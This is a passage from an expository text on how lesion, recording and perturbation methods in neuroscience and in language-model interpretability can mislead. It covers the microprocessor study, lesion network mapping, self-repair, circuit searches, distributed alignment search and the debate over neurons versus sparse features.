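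Researchers still search for the engram, the physical basis of a memory, but with much finer tools, such as light that switches chosen cells on or off. In *Reductionism in Engram Neuroscience*, Mace, O'Sullivan and Wilson (2026) defend these experiments but doubt that an engram is a stable physical thing. They propose that it is a causal pattern that different sets of cells can carry. They also describe the brain's circuits as a heterarchy, meaning that one neuron can belong to several circuits, as a drummer can play in both a rock band and a jazz quartet. Losing the drummer would hurt both groups, although neither is part of the other. If engrams are like this, an experimenter could find cells that a memory needs today without finding the causal pattern that makes them a memory.

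### The logic of dissociation

Suppose that damage to area A ruins a patient's reading but spares the ability to recognize faces. This pattern, called a single dissociation, suggests that A is for reading, but reading might simply be the harder task. Suppose both tasks draw on one resource. A healthy brain has 10 units of it, reading needs 8, and recognizing faces needs 5. Damage that leaves 6 units will then ruin reading but spare face recognition, wherever in the brain it occurs.

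A second patient, with damage to area B, can read but can't recognize faces. The two patients together form a double dissociation, which the single resource can't explain because the second patient would need fewer than 5 units to fail at recognizing faces and at least 8 to read. Neuropsychologists have long valued double dissociations for this reason.

However, ruling out a single resource doesn't establish that A does one job and B the other. For example, an animal might turn towards objects using two midbrain units. The left unit turns the animal right, and the right unit turns it left. Each unit receives +1 from an object on the side it turns towards, +1 of constant support from the cortex on its own side, and −1 of constant inhibition from the other midbrain unit. A unit produces a turn if its inputs total at least 1.

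| Parts removed | Object on the right | Object on the left |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, turns | 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, turns |
| Left cortex | 1 + 0 − 1 = 0, no turn | 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, turns |
| Right cortex | 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, turns | 1 + 0 − 1 = 0, no turn |
| Left cortex and right midbrain unit | 1 + 0 − 0 = 1, turns | No turn |

The left cortex only offsets inhibition from the other side. The last row shows this, because the animal turns right again once the right midbrain unit is removed too, even though the left cortex is still missing. James Sprague reported a recovery of this kind in cats in 1966. From the second and third rows alone, which are a perfect double dissociation, we would naturally but wrongly conclude that the left cortex detects objects on the right.

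In *On imputing function to structure from the behavioural effects of brain lesions* (2000), Malcolm Young, Claus Hilgetag and Jack Scannell simulated damage to the network that connects the thalamus and the cortex, where damage in one place lowers activity in many others. Every conventional way of inferring function from lesions, including double dissociation, readily assigned functions to the wrong structures. Lesion results were still useful in a small network that controlled turning, where they could work out what each part contributed by combining those results with knowledge of the connections and a formal definition of function.

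### A microprocessor as a test case

Inferences about the brain are hard to check because nobody knows the right answers. So in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied standard neuroscience methods to a system that engineers understand completely. They chose the MOS 6502, which was used in the Apple I and is nearly identical to the processor in an early Atari game console. Other researchers had photographed the chip under a microscope and simulated all 3,510 of its transistors accurately enough to run the original games. Jonas and Kording treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the behaviours of an animal.

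"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" disabled the transistors of a simulated chip one at a time and checked whether each of three games would still start. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and disabling any one of 1,560 others stopped all three games. A smaller group stopped only some of the games, and some of these were necessary for just one. By the usual reasoning about lesions, the chip has Donkey Kong transistors and Space Invaders transistors, and one of each would make a double dissociation.

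The chip has no part for any particular game. It fetches instructions from memory one after another and carries them out, so Donkey Kong differs from Pitfall because the program in memory is different. The transistors form simple devices such as adders, which every program can use. If only one game needed to add large numbers while starting up, removing a transistor that handles the top digit of a sum would make only that game fail. That measurement would be correct, but it would be wrong to label the transistor as specific to that game, because it helps add numbers for any program that needs it.

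Recordings were misleading in a similar way. Jonas and Kording counted each switch from off to on as a "spike", like the electrical pulse of a neuron. They then plotted every transistor's spike rate against the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen, which gave what neuroscientists call a tuning curve. A few transistors were strongly tuned to brightness, some with a single clean peak. But none of the five shown in the paper has a direct role in setting the brightness. The tuning probably arose because both the transistors' activity and the picture changed from one stage of the game to the next.

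Other methods gave partly correct results. Granger causality tests whether the past of one signal X improves predictions of another signal Y beyond what Y's own past provides:

error when predicting Y from past Y, compared with error when predicting Y from past Y and past X

If adding X helps predict Y, researchers infer that X influences Y. On the chip, this method correctly showed that the registers, which hold numbers, influence the accumulator, which holds results. But in Pitfall it missed the influence in the opposite direction, and in Donkey Kong it falsely indicated communication between two parts of the decoder that work independently. Another method compressed the activity of all the transistors into six patterns. Some of these matched the chip's clock and the signal that switches it between reading and writing memory. Both signals are real and important, but knowing about them explains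 little about how the chip computes.

The chip is hierarchical by design, so heterarchy can't be the reason for these failures. Transistors make up logic gates, gates make up adders, and adders make up the arithmetic unit. The methods failed to recover this nesting even with perfect data. They more likely failed because all three games reused the same general-purpose parts for different purposes. Jonas and Kording suggest that the lesions might have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single mathematical operation. In neuroscience, too, it is very hard to find a behaviour that requires only one kind of computation.

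The researchers warn against generalizing too readily from this chip, which differs from a brain in many ways. It has far less redundancy, for example. For 44 percent of its transistors, removing just that one stops every game. The researchers also ran only the start of each game, not actual play, and they acknowledge that larger lesions, such as removing the whole graphics chip, could separate some functions roughly. Their experiment therefore doesn't refute any particular finding about the brain, but it does undermine the hope that more data alone will correct a faulty inference, because they already had all the data there was.

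### Lesion network mapping

Patients with the same symptom often have brain damage in different places. In 2015, Aaron Boes, Michael Fox and colleagues tried to explain this by supposing that the damaged places all belong to one network. Their method, lesion network mapping, uses scans of about 1,000 healthy people rather than scans of the patients' own connections. For each lesion, researchers look up which other regions in the healthy brains have activity that correlates with activity at the lesion's location. They then combine the results for all the patients into a single map.

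By 2026, more than 200 studies had used the method, and at least seven clinical trials were relying on its maps to choose targets for brain stimulation. In *Investigating the methodological foundation of lesion network mapping*, van den Heuvel, Libedinsky and colleagues (2026) argue that it has a basic mathematical flaw. The healthy scans can be condensed into one table *C*, in which the entry C(i, r) is the average correlation between regions *i* and *r*. If each patient has a lesion in a single region, the whole procedure reduces to

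map at region r = C(lesion of patient 1, r) + C(lesion of patient 2, r) + …

Each patient's lesion corresponds to one row of the table, and the map is the sum of those rows. With many scattered lesions, the map approaches the sum of all the rows, which is the same for every disease. That sum is highest at the hubs, the regions that correlate with most of the others.

A brain with five regions is enough to see the effect. Suppose that the hub's correlation with each of the other four regions, *a* to *d*, is 0.6, and that those four have correlations of 0.2 with one another. One disease comes from lesions in *a* or *b*, and another from lesions in *c* or *d*. Leaving out each region's correlation with itself, the sums are:

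| Lesions | Hub | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First disease: a and b | 1.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Second disease: c and d | 1.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| All four regions | 2.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Both diseases appear to involve the hub, although no patient has a lesion there and the diseases share no lesion site. Any other pair of lesions outside the hub would give the same peak.

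Van den Heuvel and colleagues found this pattern in published work. They took lesions that disrupt patients' sense of controlling their own actions and moved them to random places 1,000 times. The typical random map correlated at 0.84 with the original. Lesions from a mixture of disorders and synthetic lesions also gave very similar maps. The maps stayed largely intact when the researchers scrambled the connections in the healthy brain but kept the number of connections at each region.

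They also report that the average strength of the correlation between 102 published maps was 0.40, so the maps clearly resemble each other but are far from identical. Nine basic properties of the table explain 93 percent of the variation in the maps they could recompute. That alone doesn't make the maps uninformative, since three primary colours can produce every colour on a screen and the colours still differ. A more damaging result is that 70 of the 78 maps they could test were no different from what random synthetic lesions would produce, even by a lenient standard.

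The method's developers replied quickly. Boes told The Transmitter that the convergence was a known problem that researchers could handle by comparing patients with well-matched groups (*Methodological flaw may upend network mapping tool*, 2026). Shan Siddiqi and Fox reanalysed their own data and concluded that the maps are specific to each condition. They say the critics left out the specificity test, which compares the map for one condition with maps for lesions that cause other symptoms (Askham, *‘Overdue’ debate unfurls over neuroimaging method*, 2026). Fox conceded that the developers had never published a clear guide to these steps.

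Van den Heuvel and colleagues argue in their paper that the specificity test adds little, because a large mixture of other lesions gives roughly the sum of all the rows, so the test only compares a map with that sum. This is a good reason not to treat the test as strong independent evidence, but subtracting what all maps share is still a sensible way to look for differences between them. In the five-region example, subtraction would remove the hub and leave what distinguishes *a* and *b* from *c* and *d*. František Váša, who works on neuroimaging methods at King's College London, told Askham that the truth is probably between the two camps.

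Later evidence supports a middle position. In *Robust lesion network mapping reveals genuine symptom-specific networks*, Cui, Zhu and colleagues (2026) moved each set of lesions to random positions 10,000 times, preserving their sizes, shapes and overlap, and kept only the regions where the real map exceeded the random ones. Regions remained for visual deficits, amnesia and stuttering, and the map for visual deficits identified the visual cortex, as expected. No regions remained for synthetic lesions, for a mixture of disorders, or for migraine, for which a map had been published. The migraine data included only 11 sites, so a real effect might have been too weak to detect.

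Passing this test shows that the lesions behind a symptom don't fall at random with respect to the brain's networks, but not that the map adds information beyond the lesions' locations. If most patients with visual deficits have damage in or near the visual cortex, a plain map of the damage might point to the same place. Boes recommends a stricter test, predicting the symptoms of new patients. Boes's laboratory often finds that the maps improve such predictions, but a 2020 study found that the maps failed to predict patients' deficits after a stroke.

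### Recordings from across the mouse brain

Recording from a few areas at a time can't show whether a signal is confined to those areas. The International Brain Laboratory, a collaboration of neuroscience groups, therefore trained mice on the same task in 12 laboratories and recorded from nearly the whole brain. *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour* (Meshulam, Angelaki and colleagues, 2025) describes the results. The team inserted 699 probes, thin needles covered in recording sites, into 139 mice and sampled 279 brain areas. They obtained 621,733 units, many of which mix the signals of several neurons, and 75,708 of these passed a strict test for being single neurons.

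In each trial, a striped pattern appeared on the left or right of a screen, and the mouse had to turn a wheel to bring it to the centre. Sometimes the pattern was faint or absent. One side had an 80 percent chance of being correct for a block of 20 to 100 trials, and then the odds switched without warning. When no pattern was visible, the mice still chose correctly 58.7 percent of the time, so they had learned to use the odds.

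Some signals were much more widespread than others. Information about the pattern appeared briefly in the classical visual areas and then in some midbrain and hindbrain regions that also reflected the mouse's choice. Activity related to the coming movement appeared almost everywhere, and responses to the reward were also widespread.

The mouse's prior, its expectation about which side the next pattern will appear on, is the most relevant to hierarchy. If the brain combined expectations with visual evidence only at a late stage, just before a decision, the prior should appear only in high-level areas. In *Brain-wide representations of prior information in mouse decision-making*, Findling, Hubert and colleagues (2025) calculated what an ideal observer would expect from the previous trials, then tried to decode that expectation from brain activity in the half-second or so before each pattern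 appeared, when the mice were mostly still.

Decoding a slowly changing quantity from neural recordings is risky because the recordings also drift slowly, and two drifting signals can match by chance. Findling and colleagues controlled for this by generating fake sequences of trials under the same rules and decoding the expectations those would have produced. A real result had to beat 95 percent of the fake ones. The fake sequences serve the same purpose as Hewitt and Liang's random tags for probes on language models.

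The prior was decodable in 73 of 242 regions, or 30.2 percent. Chance alone would produce about 12 at this threshold. With brain imaging data added and a strict correction for the number of regions, 58 regions remained, or 24.0 percent. They included the relay between the eye and the cortex, the primary visual cortex, motor areas and high-level frontal areas. The true share may be larger, because most regions had fewer recordings than the method needs.

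Findling and colleagues conclude that the prior isn't confined to decision-making areas, and they consider the result consistent with a brain that makes inferences through loops between areas. The spread across early and late areas is strong evidence against the late-stage account. The evidence for loops is weaker, because the decoding results would look much the same if one area worked out the prior and sent copies to all the others. To trace the direction of flow, the team used Granger causality and found more closed loops of three regions than expected by chance. That counts against a one-way broadcast, but the same method produced some wrong arrows when applied to the microprocessor.

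Decoding the prior from a region also does not show that the region uses it. The decoded prior did predict which way the mice would turn when they saw no pattern, so it is related to behaviour. But Meshulam and colleagues note that experimenters have sometimes silenced regions identified from recordings and seen little effect on the animals' behaviour.

Describing a signal as widespread can also hide large differences between brain areas. In *Brain-wide analysis reveals movement encoding structured across and within brain areas*, Wang, Kurgyis and colleagues (2025) analysed more than 50,000 neurons in mice that licked to the left or right depending on the pitch of a tone. They predicted each neuron's activity from video of the mouse's face and paws. Movement signals appeared across the brain, but the video explained more of the variation in activity in the medulla, at the base of the brain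 (17.6 percent), than in the midbrain (10.4 percent). The most flexible of their three prediction methods explained several times as much variation as the simplest, but all three ranked the brain areas in the same order.

Wang and colleagues also shifted the video forwards and backwards in time. Later frames should best predict the activity of neurons that help to cause a movement, and earlier frames should best predict the activity of neurons that respond to one. Neurons in the medulla showed a strong bias towards later frames, which fits its known role in controlling the face and mouth. Other areas contained both kinds of neuron. A map of only whether each area carries a movement signal would have been nearly uniform and would not have shown these differences.

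### From lesions to ablations

An ablation is a lesion to an artificial network, and a probe decodes a variable from the network's activations, as neuroscientists do from recorded neurons. Researchers in both fields can therefore make the same errors. A part of a language model, like a transistor, can be necessary for one task and not another without being specialized for either. A property can be decoded from many layers because one layer computed it and the residual stream carried it to later ones, much as a single brain area might broadcast the prior to other areas.

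Lesions and recordings are much cleaner in artificial networks than in brains. A researcher can record every activation in a network at once, whereas the brain-wide map's 75,708 cleanly separated neurons, pooled from 139 mice, are about one in a thousand of the roughly 70 million in a mouse brain. No animal repeats a trial in exactly the same state, but a network with fixed weights and inputs can repeat a run exactly, so any change in the output comes from the intervention. Strokes and tumours cross the borders between areas, and the brain reorganizes itself afterwards. An ablation removes exactly what the researcher chooses, leaves the weights unchanged and is easy to undo, although other parts of the network may still compensate within the same run.

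Being able to edit a model at will also makes it practical to remove parts in combination, which was the only way to expose the mistake in the case of the turning animal. But the number of combinations grows quickly with the number of parts. A chip with 3,510 transistors has about 6.2 million pairs, and a language model has far more parts than the chip.

Better access isn't enough to explain how a system works. Jonas and Kording could also record everything, repeat every run and disable any transistor, but they still didn't recover how the chip works. Kästner and Crook (2024) nevertheless argue, in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, that researchers should study complex AI systems as biologists study organisms, using strategies such as breaking a function into simpler ones, finding the parts responsible and testing them by experiment. These parts can include distributed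 representations, not just single neurons.

Their example is CLIP, a model that matches images with text. Sticking a label with the word "phone" on an apple made CLIP classify it as a phone. Ordinary reliability tests hadn't predicted this mistake, and highlighting the label as the important part of the image didn't explain it. Researchers who examined the network found neurons that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name. This finding made the mistake easy to understand and to predict in new images.

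Kästner and Crook want researchers to coordinate their methods, using patterns in recordings to form hypotheses and interventions to test them. The microprocessor study, which is the obvious objection to this proposal, tested each method largely on its own. Combining the methods could have exposed the chip's false tuning to brightness. An experimenter could have forced one of the tuned transistors on or off and checked whether the pixels changed as its tuning curve predicted.

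Artificial networks also make it easier to isolate a single operation, which Jonas and Kording thought their lesion experiments didn't do. They used only whole games because neuroscientists can't load a simpler program into an animal. A researcher studying a language model can come much closer to isolating one operation by writing thousands of prompts that differ only in the numbers to add or the name to recall.

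## Do the methods find computation that is spread over many parts?

A single operation, such as recalling a name, may depend on many parts of a network at once. Most interpretability methods test one part at a time, so what they find depends on how the parts combine.

Suppose two parts of a network, *a* and *b*, form an OR gate, so the output is on if at least one of them is on. When both are on, removing either one changes nothing because the other is enough. Removing both turns the output off. If a researcher instead starts from a run in which both parts are off, restoring either one turns the output on, so this test detects both.

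An AND gate gives the opposite results because it needs both parts. Removing either part turns the output off, but restoring only one part in a run where both are off leaves the output off. The table also includes a network that averages its two parts.

| Change in output | OR | AND | (*a* + *b*)/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove *a* when both are on | 0 | −1 | −½ |
| Remove both | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Restore *a* when both are off | +1 | 0 | +½ |
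| Shapley value of *a* | ½ | ½ | ½ |

The last row shows the Shapley value, which comes from game theory. To compute it, we switch the parts on one by one, record how much each adds to the output, and average each part's contributions over every possible order. In the OR gate, *a* adds 1 if it comes first and 0 if it comes second. In the AND gate, it adds 0 if it comes first and 1 if it comes second. The average is ½ in both gates, for *b* as well as *a*.

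The Shapley value therefore detects both parts of either gate, but it can't distinguish between the gates. That takes a second number:

interaction = output with both − output with only *a* − output with only *b* + output with neither

The interaction is −1 for OR, +1 for AND and 0 for the average. A negative interaction means the parts can substitute for each other, and a positive one means each depends on the other.

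*Downstream network transformations dissociate neural activity from causal functional contributions* compares the parts of a network to players in an orchestra. In this analogy, if one string player leaves, the others usually cover the gap, so each has a small Shapley value. But the string section's values can add up to a large number, because the performance would suffer badly without the section. A Shapley value covers the entire performance, so it doesn't show when each player matters.

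In *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022) lesioned the nodes and links of a small network that plays a classic arcade game, first one at a time and then several at once. The single lesions gave biased results and missed important details that the multiple lesions captured.

Calculating exact Shapley values requires testing every combination of parts. Ten parts have 1,024 combinations, but the 144 attention heads in GPT-2 small have about 2 × 10⁴³, so researchers have to sample them. *Technical considerations of a game-theoretical approach for lesion symptom mapping* describes the same kind of analysis for stroke patients. Sixteen brain regions have 65,536 combinations of damaged and intact regions, and researchers can study only the ones that strokes happen to produce.

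### Self-repair in language models

The backup heads in GPT-2 small behave somewhat like an OR gate. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found similar behavior between whole attention layers in a 7-billion-parameter Google DeepMind model. They used prompts about facts, such as which sport Honus Wagner played.

They measured each layer's importance in two ways. The direct effect is how much the layer's own output raises the score of the model's top answer, which they calculated by applying the model's final unembedding step to that output. The total effect is how much the score falls when they replace the layer's output with its output from other prompts. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although it should usually be at least as large because replacing a layer's output can also disrupt later layers that rely on it.

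In one example, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute more to the answer. This is called the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads when one is cut off. Some later MLP layers had been lowering the answer's score, and they lowered it less after the ablation. Randomly switching off parts of a network during training could teach it to cope with missing parts, but this model wasn't trained that way.

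Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated single attention heads on ordinary text. They defined self-repair as

self-repair = change in the right token's score − change in the head's direct effect

If a head adds 0.5 to the score and removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. Self-repair occurred in models of several families and sizes, but it was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes it exceeded the head's original contribution, so the model did better without the head.

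Possibly 30 percent of the self-repair came from the final normalization step, which involves no backup part at all. This step divides the residual stream by a number *S* that is proportional to the stream's length. Removing a head usually shortens the stream, so the new divisor *S′* is smaller and every remaining contribution grows. If nothing else changes,

change in score = (S/S′ − 1) × old score + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

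Suppose the old score is 15, the head contributed 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. The score then changes by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21. The 2 percent change in scale has made up for more than half of the 0.5 loss, although no other part has taken over the head's function.

Opposition between layers can also look like self-repair. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined this opposition in intact models by comparing the directions of the vectors that different layers add to the residual stream. The measure was cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposites. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, neighbouring layers had an average similarity of about −0.2, while layers further apart showed no opposition on average. Two random vectors in a space with as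 many dimensions as Llama's would almost never have a similarity as low as −0.1.

The opposition is absent early in training and develops as the model learns. When Patrawala and colleagues changed the strength of one layer's contribution, the next layer adjusted its correction roughly in proportion. Suppose one layer adds 1 to a score and the next responds by subtracting 0.2. Removing the first layer's contribution also removes the correction, so the score falls by only 0.8. A researcher who expected it to fall by 1 would count the 0.2 difference as self-repair.

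This explanation agrees with what Ahmad and colleagues found when they gradually weakened a true-or-false signal. But Patrawala and colleagues saw no systematic opposition between neighbouring layers in GPT-2, so this explanation can't account for that model's backup heads. Self-repair seems to have several causes, and the amount of self-repair is a poor measure of how many parts can do the same job.

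### AND, OR and additive gates

Most circuit searches only test the effect of removing parts of a model. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) shows that such searches can recover all of an AND gate or an additive gate, but not all of an OR gate. Of the OR gate's two inputs, ACDC keeps only the one it tests second. Attribution patching misses both, because an OR gate amounts to min(a + b, 1), which has zero slope when both inputs are 1.

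Searches that only restore activations can instead miss inputs to AND gates. Chen and colleagues therefore run both kinds of search. They label a connection AND if only the removal search finds it, OR if only the restoration search finds it, and additive if both do.

The experiments used GPT-2 small, with three search algorithms and three tasks, including name completion. When circuits had the same number of connections, cutting out the one from the combined search damaged the model's performance more than cutting out the one from a removal search. This suggests that the removal search had left working backups out of its circuit. The combined search also gave more consistent results. With one algorithm, its 1,000-connection circuits for name completion differed between random seeds by about 90 fewer connections on average than those from the removal search.

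The labels also fit what researchers already knew about the heads in the name-completion circuit. Inputs to an OR gate almost always came from heads that do the same job, as expected if they back each other up. Inputs to an AND gate usually came from heads with different jobs. For example, a head that continues a repeated pattern needed one input from a head that detects repeated words and another from a head that tracks which word came before.

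However, the combined circuits generally reproduced the model's output no better than the ordinary ones, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. This follows from the logic of an OR gate, which needs only one working input to produce its output. A researcher who checks only whether a circuit reproduces the model's behaviour won't notice that the other input is missing.

Chen and colleagues' claim that any circuit consists of AND, OR and additive gates is also too broad. An exclusive-or gate's output is on when exactly one input is on. Removing one input when both are on changes the output, and so does restoring one when both are off. Both searches would detect the gate, so their rule would label it additive.

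### Does locating a fact show where to edit it?

If a method has found where a model stores a fact, that should be a good place to change it. Causal tracing is a restoration test for finding such places. A researcher adds noise to the subject of a sentence such as "The Eiffel Tower is in" until the model no longer answers "Paris", then restores the original activations one at a time to see which ones bring the answer back.

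Peter Hase and colleagues tested this expectation in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023). They found that causal tracing results didn't predict which layer was best to edit. They could change a fact by altering weights in layers where tracing had found little sign of it.

Tracing can correctly find what produces an answer even when an edit somewhere else changes that answer. Suppose a model answers "Paris" whenever *a* + *b* is positive, with *a* = 1 and *b* = 0. Tracing correctly finds that *a* produces the answer. An editor can still change the answer by setting *b* to −2, although *b* contributed nothing before. The edit shows that *b* can override the fact, but it doesn't show that the fact was stored in *b*.

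More recent work suggests that facts are spread over many neurons. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from Anthropic's fellowship programme, found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. But those neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact, so a researcher can still interpret each one.

An edit may also work without removing the original fact, just as setting *b* to −2 leaves *a* unchanged. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined models that other researchers had trained to "unlearn" hazardous knowledge about cybersecurity. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. Someone who tested the models only by asking them questions could easily mistake hidden knowledge for removed knowledge.

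### Distributed alignment search

Swapping or removing neurons, even several at once, can fail if the network stores a variable in a combination of them. Suppose a network receives two pairs of objects. It should answer "yes" if both pairs match or neither does, and "no" if only one does. Let *u* be 1 if the first pair matches and 0 if it doesn't, and let *v* be the same for the second pair. The network stores them in two neurons:

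n₁ = u + v, n₂ = u − v

In one run only the first pair matches, so *u* is 1, *v* is 0 and the neurons are (1, 1). In another run only the second pair matches, so *u* is 0, *v* is 1 and the neurons are (1, −1). The answer is "no" in both runs. If a researcher could copy only *u* from the second run into the first, *u* and *v* would both be 0, so the answer should become "yes".

No swap of neurons can do this. The first neuron has the same value in both runs, so copying it changes nothing. Copying the second neuron, or both, reproduces the second run, and the answer is still "no". Someone searching over neurons would wrongly conclude that the network doesn't keep *u* as a separate variable. But *u* is (n₁ + n₂)/2, a direction between the two neurons' axes.

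Distributed alignment search, which Atticus Geiger and colleagues developed, looks for such directions. The researcher first proposes an algorithm that the network might use, such as computing *u* and *v* and then comparing them. The search then works as follows:

1. Run the network on two inputs and take the activations of one layer from each run.
2. Rotate both sets of activations into new coordinates.
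3. Copy the coordinates that stand for *u* from the second run into the first.
4. Rotate the result back and let the network finish the first run.
5. Compare its answer with what the proposed algorithm gives after the same change to *u*.

Training adjusts the rotation to make the answers agree as often as possible. The final score is the share of new cases in which they agree. In the example, a suitable rotation lets the researcher copy *u* alone, which sets the neurons to (0, 0) and changes the answer to "yes". The method therefore finds a variable that no test of whole neurons could isolate.

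### What if the map is too powerful?

The search assumes that a rotation is enough to reveal the variable. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (July 2025), Sutter, Minder and colleagues examined what happens without this restriction. They trained a small network with three layers of 16 neurons on a version of the matching task. Matching variables to single neurons generally gave the worst results. Rotations did better, but their accuracy fell sharply at the third layer. This drop could mean that the network keeps *u* and *v* separate in the early layers and has merged them by the third.

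They then replaced the rotation with a neural network that can bend the space of activations as well as rotate it. The difference between the layers disappeared, and accuracy was nearly perfect in all of them.

Sutter and colleagues also proved that such a map, if it can be arbitrarily complex, can align almost any algorithm with any network that performs the task. The proof mainly assumes that different inputs always produce different activations and that, for each possible output, every layer has some setting of its activations that produces it. The map can then identify the input from the activations, compute the algorithm's variables itself, and choose activations that make the network give the required answer. As with a nonlinear probe, the map performs the computation that the researcher attributes to the network.

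Flexible maps can also do this in practice. They scored over 80 percent on networks with random weights, which had learned nothing. On a name-completion task, they reached 100 percent on language models with random weights. They also aligned the algorithm with two trained models that were too small to do the task.

Some results were less damaging. With one of the proposed algorithms for the matching task, even the flexible map stayed at around 50 percent, probably because it still wasn't powerful enough. The maps for name completion also failed on sentences with names that hadn't appeared in training, so testing on new names would have exposed the false alignment.

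Rotations can't imitate an algorithm as easily, and their scores followed the language model's progress during training more closely. But rotations sometimes scored higher than the model, which suggests that a rotation can also learn part of the task. Distributed alignment search is still useful for finding variables that lie along straight directions. A drop in its score at some layer shows that a rotation can no longer isolate the variable there, but the network may still store it in another form.

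### Superposition and the strong feature hypothesis

A spread-out code is easier to study if it breaks down into simple pieces. Anthropic (2023) argued that neurons aren't the right pieces because many respond to several unrelated things. For instance, one neuron in the image model Inception v1 responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

The usual explanation was superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction. Two neurons can hold three features if the directions are 120 degrees apart:

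(1, 0), (−½, √3/2), (−½, −√3/2)

If only the first feature is active, measuring the activation along the three directions gives 1, −½ and −½, and setting the negative values to zero leaves just the first. If two features are active, each measures ½ instead of 1, so the scheme works best when few features are active at once. The second neuron is part of two features, so its activity alone is ambiguous.

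A sparse autoencoder tries to recover such features. Like a transcoder, it learns a large dictionary of directions, but it reconstructs the activation it receives instead of the output of an MLP. It describes each activation *c* as a sum of a few dictionary directions *v*ᵢ with strengths βᵢ, plus an error *e*:

c = β₁v₁ + β₂v₂ + … + e

According to the strong feature hypothesis, everything a network computes consists of features like these, so a complete list of them and their connections would explain the network. Lewis Smith argued against it in *The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024). He used the philosopher Daniel Dennett's example of someone saying that a chess program "thinks it should get its queen out early". This description may be true and useful even though nothing inside the program represents that rule. The habit comes from how all the program's parts work together,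 so a list of what each part represents wouldn't include it.

Even when features exist, a sparse dictionary may divide them differently from the network. For example, later parts of the network might read each digit of the three-unit binary code for the numbers 0 to 7 separately. A dictionary with one feature for each digit needs 1.5 active features on average, while one with a feature for each number from 1 to 7 never needs more than one. Both reconstruct the activations perfectly, but a penalty on active features favours the dictionary of numbers, even though the network uses the digits.

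Patrawala and colleagues found that a layer almost completely cancels part of what the previous layer wrote and strengthens a smaller part. They suggest that each layer writes candidate features and the next removes the unsuitable ones. If so, another problem is that a dictionary for a single layer could include many features that the next layer removes.

### The return to neurons

By late 2026, several research groups were arguing that neurons had been the right units. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's computations can be described as sparsely with the neurons in its MLPs as with features from sparse autoencoders. About 100 neurons were enough to control whether a model made its verbs agree with their subjects.

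*Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay by Cammarata, went further. Cammarata works at the interpretability company Goodfire and had helped publish the original evidence for superposition. The essay counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately and estimates that about 90 percent of these "poles" in Qwen3-32B, an open language model, have one main job. Another 7 percent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent remain unexplained. A 2023 project that Cammarata started at OpenAI had found only about 1.7 percent of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure.

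Cammarata attributes much of the difference to better tools and newer models. One neuron responded to text about the Titanic but also seemed to have unrelated functions. In those other cases, it was often predicting that "boat" would come next, which the tool had missed because it used only the preceding words. Other neurons develop new functions from old ones. One first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the neuron's final behavior might think its functions were unrelated.

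The 90 percent is a preliminary estimate, and Cammarata warns that it depends on what counts as one job and on how many weak activations to include. Shone and Dunlap reached a similar conclusion by looking at what neurons add to a model's output as well as what activates them. They found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1 percent of cases.

Their measure covers only neurons that do two jobs at once, so it leaves out a neuron that does different jobs at different times. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B promotes the output "John" when a prompt concerns John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords, and also when a prompt asks who wrote the fourth Gospel. The neuron looks confusing if a researcher examines the prompts that activate it, because they have little in common, but simple if the researcher examines its output, which is the same each time.

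In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the companion study to Cammarata's essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) also tested how well short descriptions predict when neurons activate. They gave the descriptions to another AI model, which could distinguish text that activates a neuron from random text with 95 percent accuracy, though random text is an easy comparison. In a harder test, they removed a neuron and used its description to simulate its strong activations, which repaired 73 percent of the damage that a simulation could have repaired. They also report that some neurons serve several unrelated functions.

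A computation can still be spread over many neurons when each neuron is clear. Tigges and colleagues studied a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its blocks of neurons for each token. They removed the weakest 92.2 percent of activations in the chosen blocks, and the model's average prediction error rose by only 2.9 percent. A reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), measured how many neurons 23 open models needed to keep the rise in error within 2.9 percent. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the smallest model needed 37.9 percent of its neurons, or about 14,000 per token, and the largest needed 21.5 percent, or about 286,000.

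Those totals cover everything the model does at a token, so the mechanism for one behaviour could be much smaller, as the 100 neurons for verb agreement suggest. The late 2026 findings are good evidence that most neurons don't combine unrelated concepts at random, which weakens the case for replacing them with a learned dictionary. They are weaker evidence for the strong feature hypothesis, because every part of Dennett's chess program could have one clear job without any of those jobs being to bring the queen out early.

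## Is depth different from recurrence?

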